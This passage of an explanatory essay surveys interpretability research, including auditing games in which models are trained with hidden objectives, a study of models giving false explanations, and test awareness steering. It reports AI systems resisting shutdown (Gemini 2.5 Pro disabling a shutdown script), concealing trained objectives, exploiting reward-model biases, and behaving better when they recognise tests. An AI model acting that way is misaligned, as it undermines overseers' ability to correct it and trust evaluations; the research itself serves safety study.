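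In one experiment, modeled on studies of brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. Transistors form simple circuits for operations such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it needs a circuit that has been broken. A careless researcher might instead have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also recorded the transistors' activity, compared it with the brightness of the picture, and searched for overall patterns. They found plenty of structure but nothing like the explanation an engineer would give, in which transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders and memory registers, and these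 carry out a program's instructions.

According to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), neuroscientists rarely specify what kind of understanding they want, but it is usually a simplified account of the steps by which a system processes information. Such an account exists for the chip, but the methods didn't produce it. This is good evidence that researchers can collect correct measurements of a system's parts without coming to understand the whole. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, where researchers can do more than disable one part at a time. When they patch activations or rebuild a circuit by hand, they test a specific hypothesis about what a component computes. Unlike a trained network, a chip is designed by people in neat levels, which arguably should have made it easier to understand.

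### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on a language model, planting an objective in it for other researchers to find. Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and not to reveal why it did so. The model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models, not only 47 separate habits.

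Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Amodei describes the exercise without these details, but says that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

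The result shows that people can find a planted objective without knowing what to look for. It doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because every team with the weights also had the training data, which included documents describing the biases. A model that developed a bad objective by itself would come with no such documents. A team with the weights but not the data would have made the comparison much more informative. In a later study, Marks and colleagues, who already knew the planted objective, also got relevant information from the model by having it write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. This method doesn't require examining the model's activations.

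In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) automated the exercise and ran it on a larger scale. They trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and had an AI investigator examine them with different tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to investigate than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained their model partly on such documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases.

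### Can explanations predict new behaviour?

Other tests from 2026 come closer to the standards of Feynman and de Regt, because someone has to use an explanation to predict what a model will do on inputs they haven't seen before.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make decisions by following a hidden decision tree. Some models described their tree truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different tree. An AI agent saw a model's decisions on ten queries and had to predict the model's decisions on other queries, with or without the output of one interpretability tool.

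When the models explained themselves truthfully, questioning them worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, methods that use gradients to measure how much each part of the input matters raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The paper calls the underlying problem the *elicitation confounder*. If a tool seems to reveal a behaviour that the model would have described when asked, the result doesn't show that the tool helped.

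These results are discouraging for the methods that have produced the most detailed explanations of large models. But the task favours the methods that did best, because a small decision tree depends on only a few properties of a query, so knowing which parts of the input matter reveals much of the rule. A circuit might be more useful for predicting behaviour that involves several steps, such as finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

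*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also scores a tool by how much better an agent with the tool makes predictions than an agent without it. It warns that results may depend heavily on how researchers planted a behaviour and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It rates four common families of methods by these standards and finds that none meets all three. Sparse autoencoders, for example, fail on reproducibility.

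A predictive test measures understanding only if it limits what the predictor may do. An agent that could run a copy of the model would get every prediction right without learning how the model works. In the test of 720 models, the agent had ten examples and the output of one tool, so it had to generalise. Even so, an agent can raise its score by picking up a rough statistical pattern. Researchers can make this harder by choosing inputs for which the proposed explanation and the obvious pattern lead to different predictions. Gao and colleagues did this with long lists, where their account of a bracket circuit implied that the model would make mistakes.

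### Usefulness on chosen tasks

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations. In hindsight, nobody knew what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be. The team learned more from testing concrete predictions, such as that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data. That prediction turned out to be mostly false.

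The team now starts from a goal for future AI systems and picks a *proxy task*, something measurable on current models where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They stated in the prompt that shutdown did, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

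The best case for this approach is an investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. Researchers derived a direction for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate to about 8%. They understood the model's internals only roughly, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction. But without some work on activations, the developers might have believed that the 0% rate was accurate.

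The 8% figure is hard to interpret because some of the bad behaviour might be a side effect of subtracting the direction, rather than a result of the model's belief that nobody was testing it. Google DeepMind names this as a core difficulty, and solving it requires a better understanding of the mechanism.

Success on this approach means doing well on a proxy task and, when the contribution is a new method, beating simpler methods. The task can itself be about understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving people. Google DeepMind acknowledges that researchers can optimize too much for a proxy. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes that it should lie would do very well on a test full of such statements but would miss a model that lies without writing this.

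A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Both can be true. The first point is a reason for some researchers to ignore proxy tasks, and Google DeepMind doesn't dispute that. It says ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, but recommends that most additional researchers do something else.

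### Complete understanding

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, thinks ambitious interpretability is still viable, despite claims to the contrary. He compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each message provides a little information, and a programmer can follow a wrong idea for hours. A debugger shows the program's internal state, which may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

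His strongest case involves behaviour that tests are unlikely to reveal. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a million. If developers test it on 100,000 random inputs, they have a 90% chance of missing the problem. An explanation of the mechanism could reveal the problem without that input, provided the explanation covers the part of the model where the problem lies.

Gao has no exact definition of full understanding but proposes measuring progress towards it. For features, researchers would replace the real activations with those predicted from the written explanations and see whether the model still works as well. Passing this test is much harder than getting a good correlation for each label separately. For circuits, he suggests *causal scrubbing*, in which researchers swap activations between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is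 right, the output should stay about the same.

For example, the nine-parameter network for "exclusive or" computes y = h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ counts the inputs that are on. We can test the claim that h₁ only indicates whether *any* input is on by running the network on the inputs 1, 0 and replacing h₁ with its value for the inputs 1, 1. If the claim were true, the output would stay the same. Instead, changing h₁ from 1 to 2 changes the output from 1 to 2, so the claim is false.

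Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones for now. He still sees progress. The circuit for names in GPT-2 small uses 26 heads with 64 channels each, whereas his group explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in networks it trained for the purpose. Randomly chosen neurons from these networks are far less interpretable than those in the circuits. The next milestone he envisions is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" and says it has a long way to go before it reaches the company's most powerful models.

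Explaining the phenomena of deep learning can make large models understandable only if they contain something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend what they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. AI Frontiers objects that it is only an assumption that specific processes a human could grasp exist, and notes that people can't explain how they make their own decisions either. The evidence so far supports the hypothesis for small networks and for selected behaviours of large ones. Nobody has tested it on a random sample of a large model's behaviours, which would be a fairer test than studying another hand-picked circuit.

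The reader who doubted that anyone could hold a whole model in mind also considered a weaker goal, in which human answers about a model are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. Backup components and attention heads that work against the right answer had made the reader less hopeful about this goal too, and the reader wondered why it should still be called ambitious. The question is reasonable, but the two camps would still accept different evidence. If a simple direction stopped a model from deceiving people in every test, Google DeepMind would count that as a success. Gao would want to know what the direction represents and what else in the model could produce the same deception without it.
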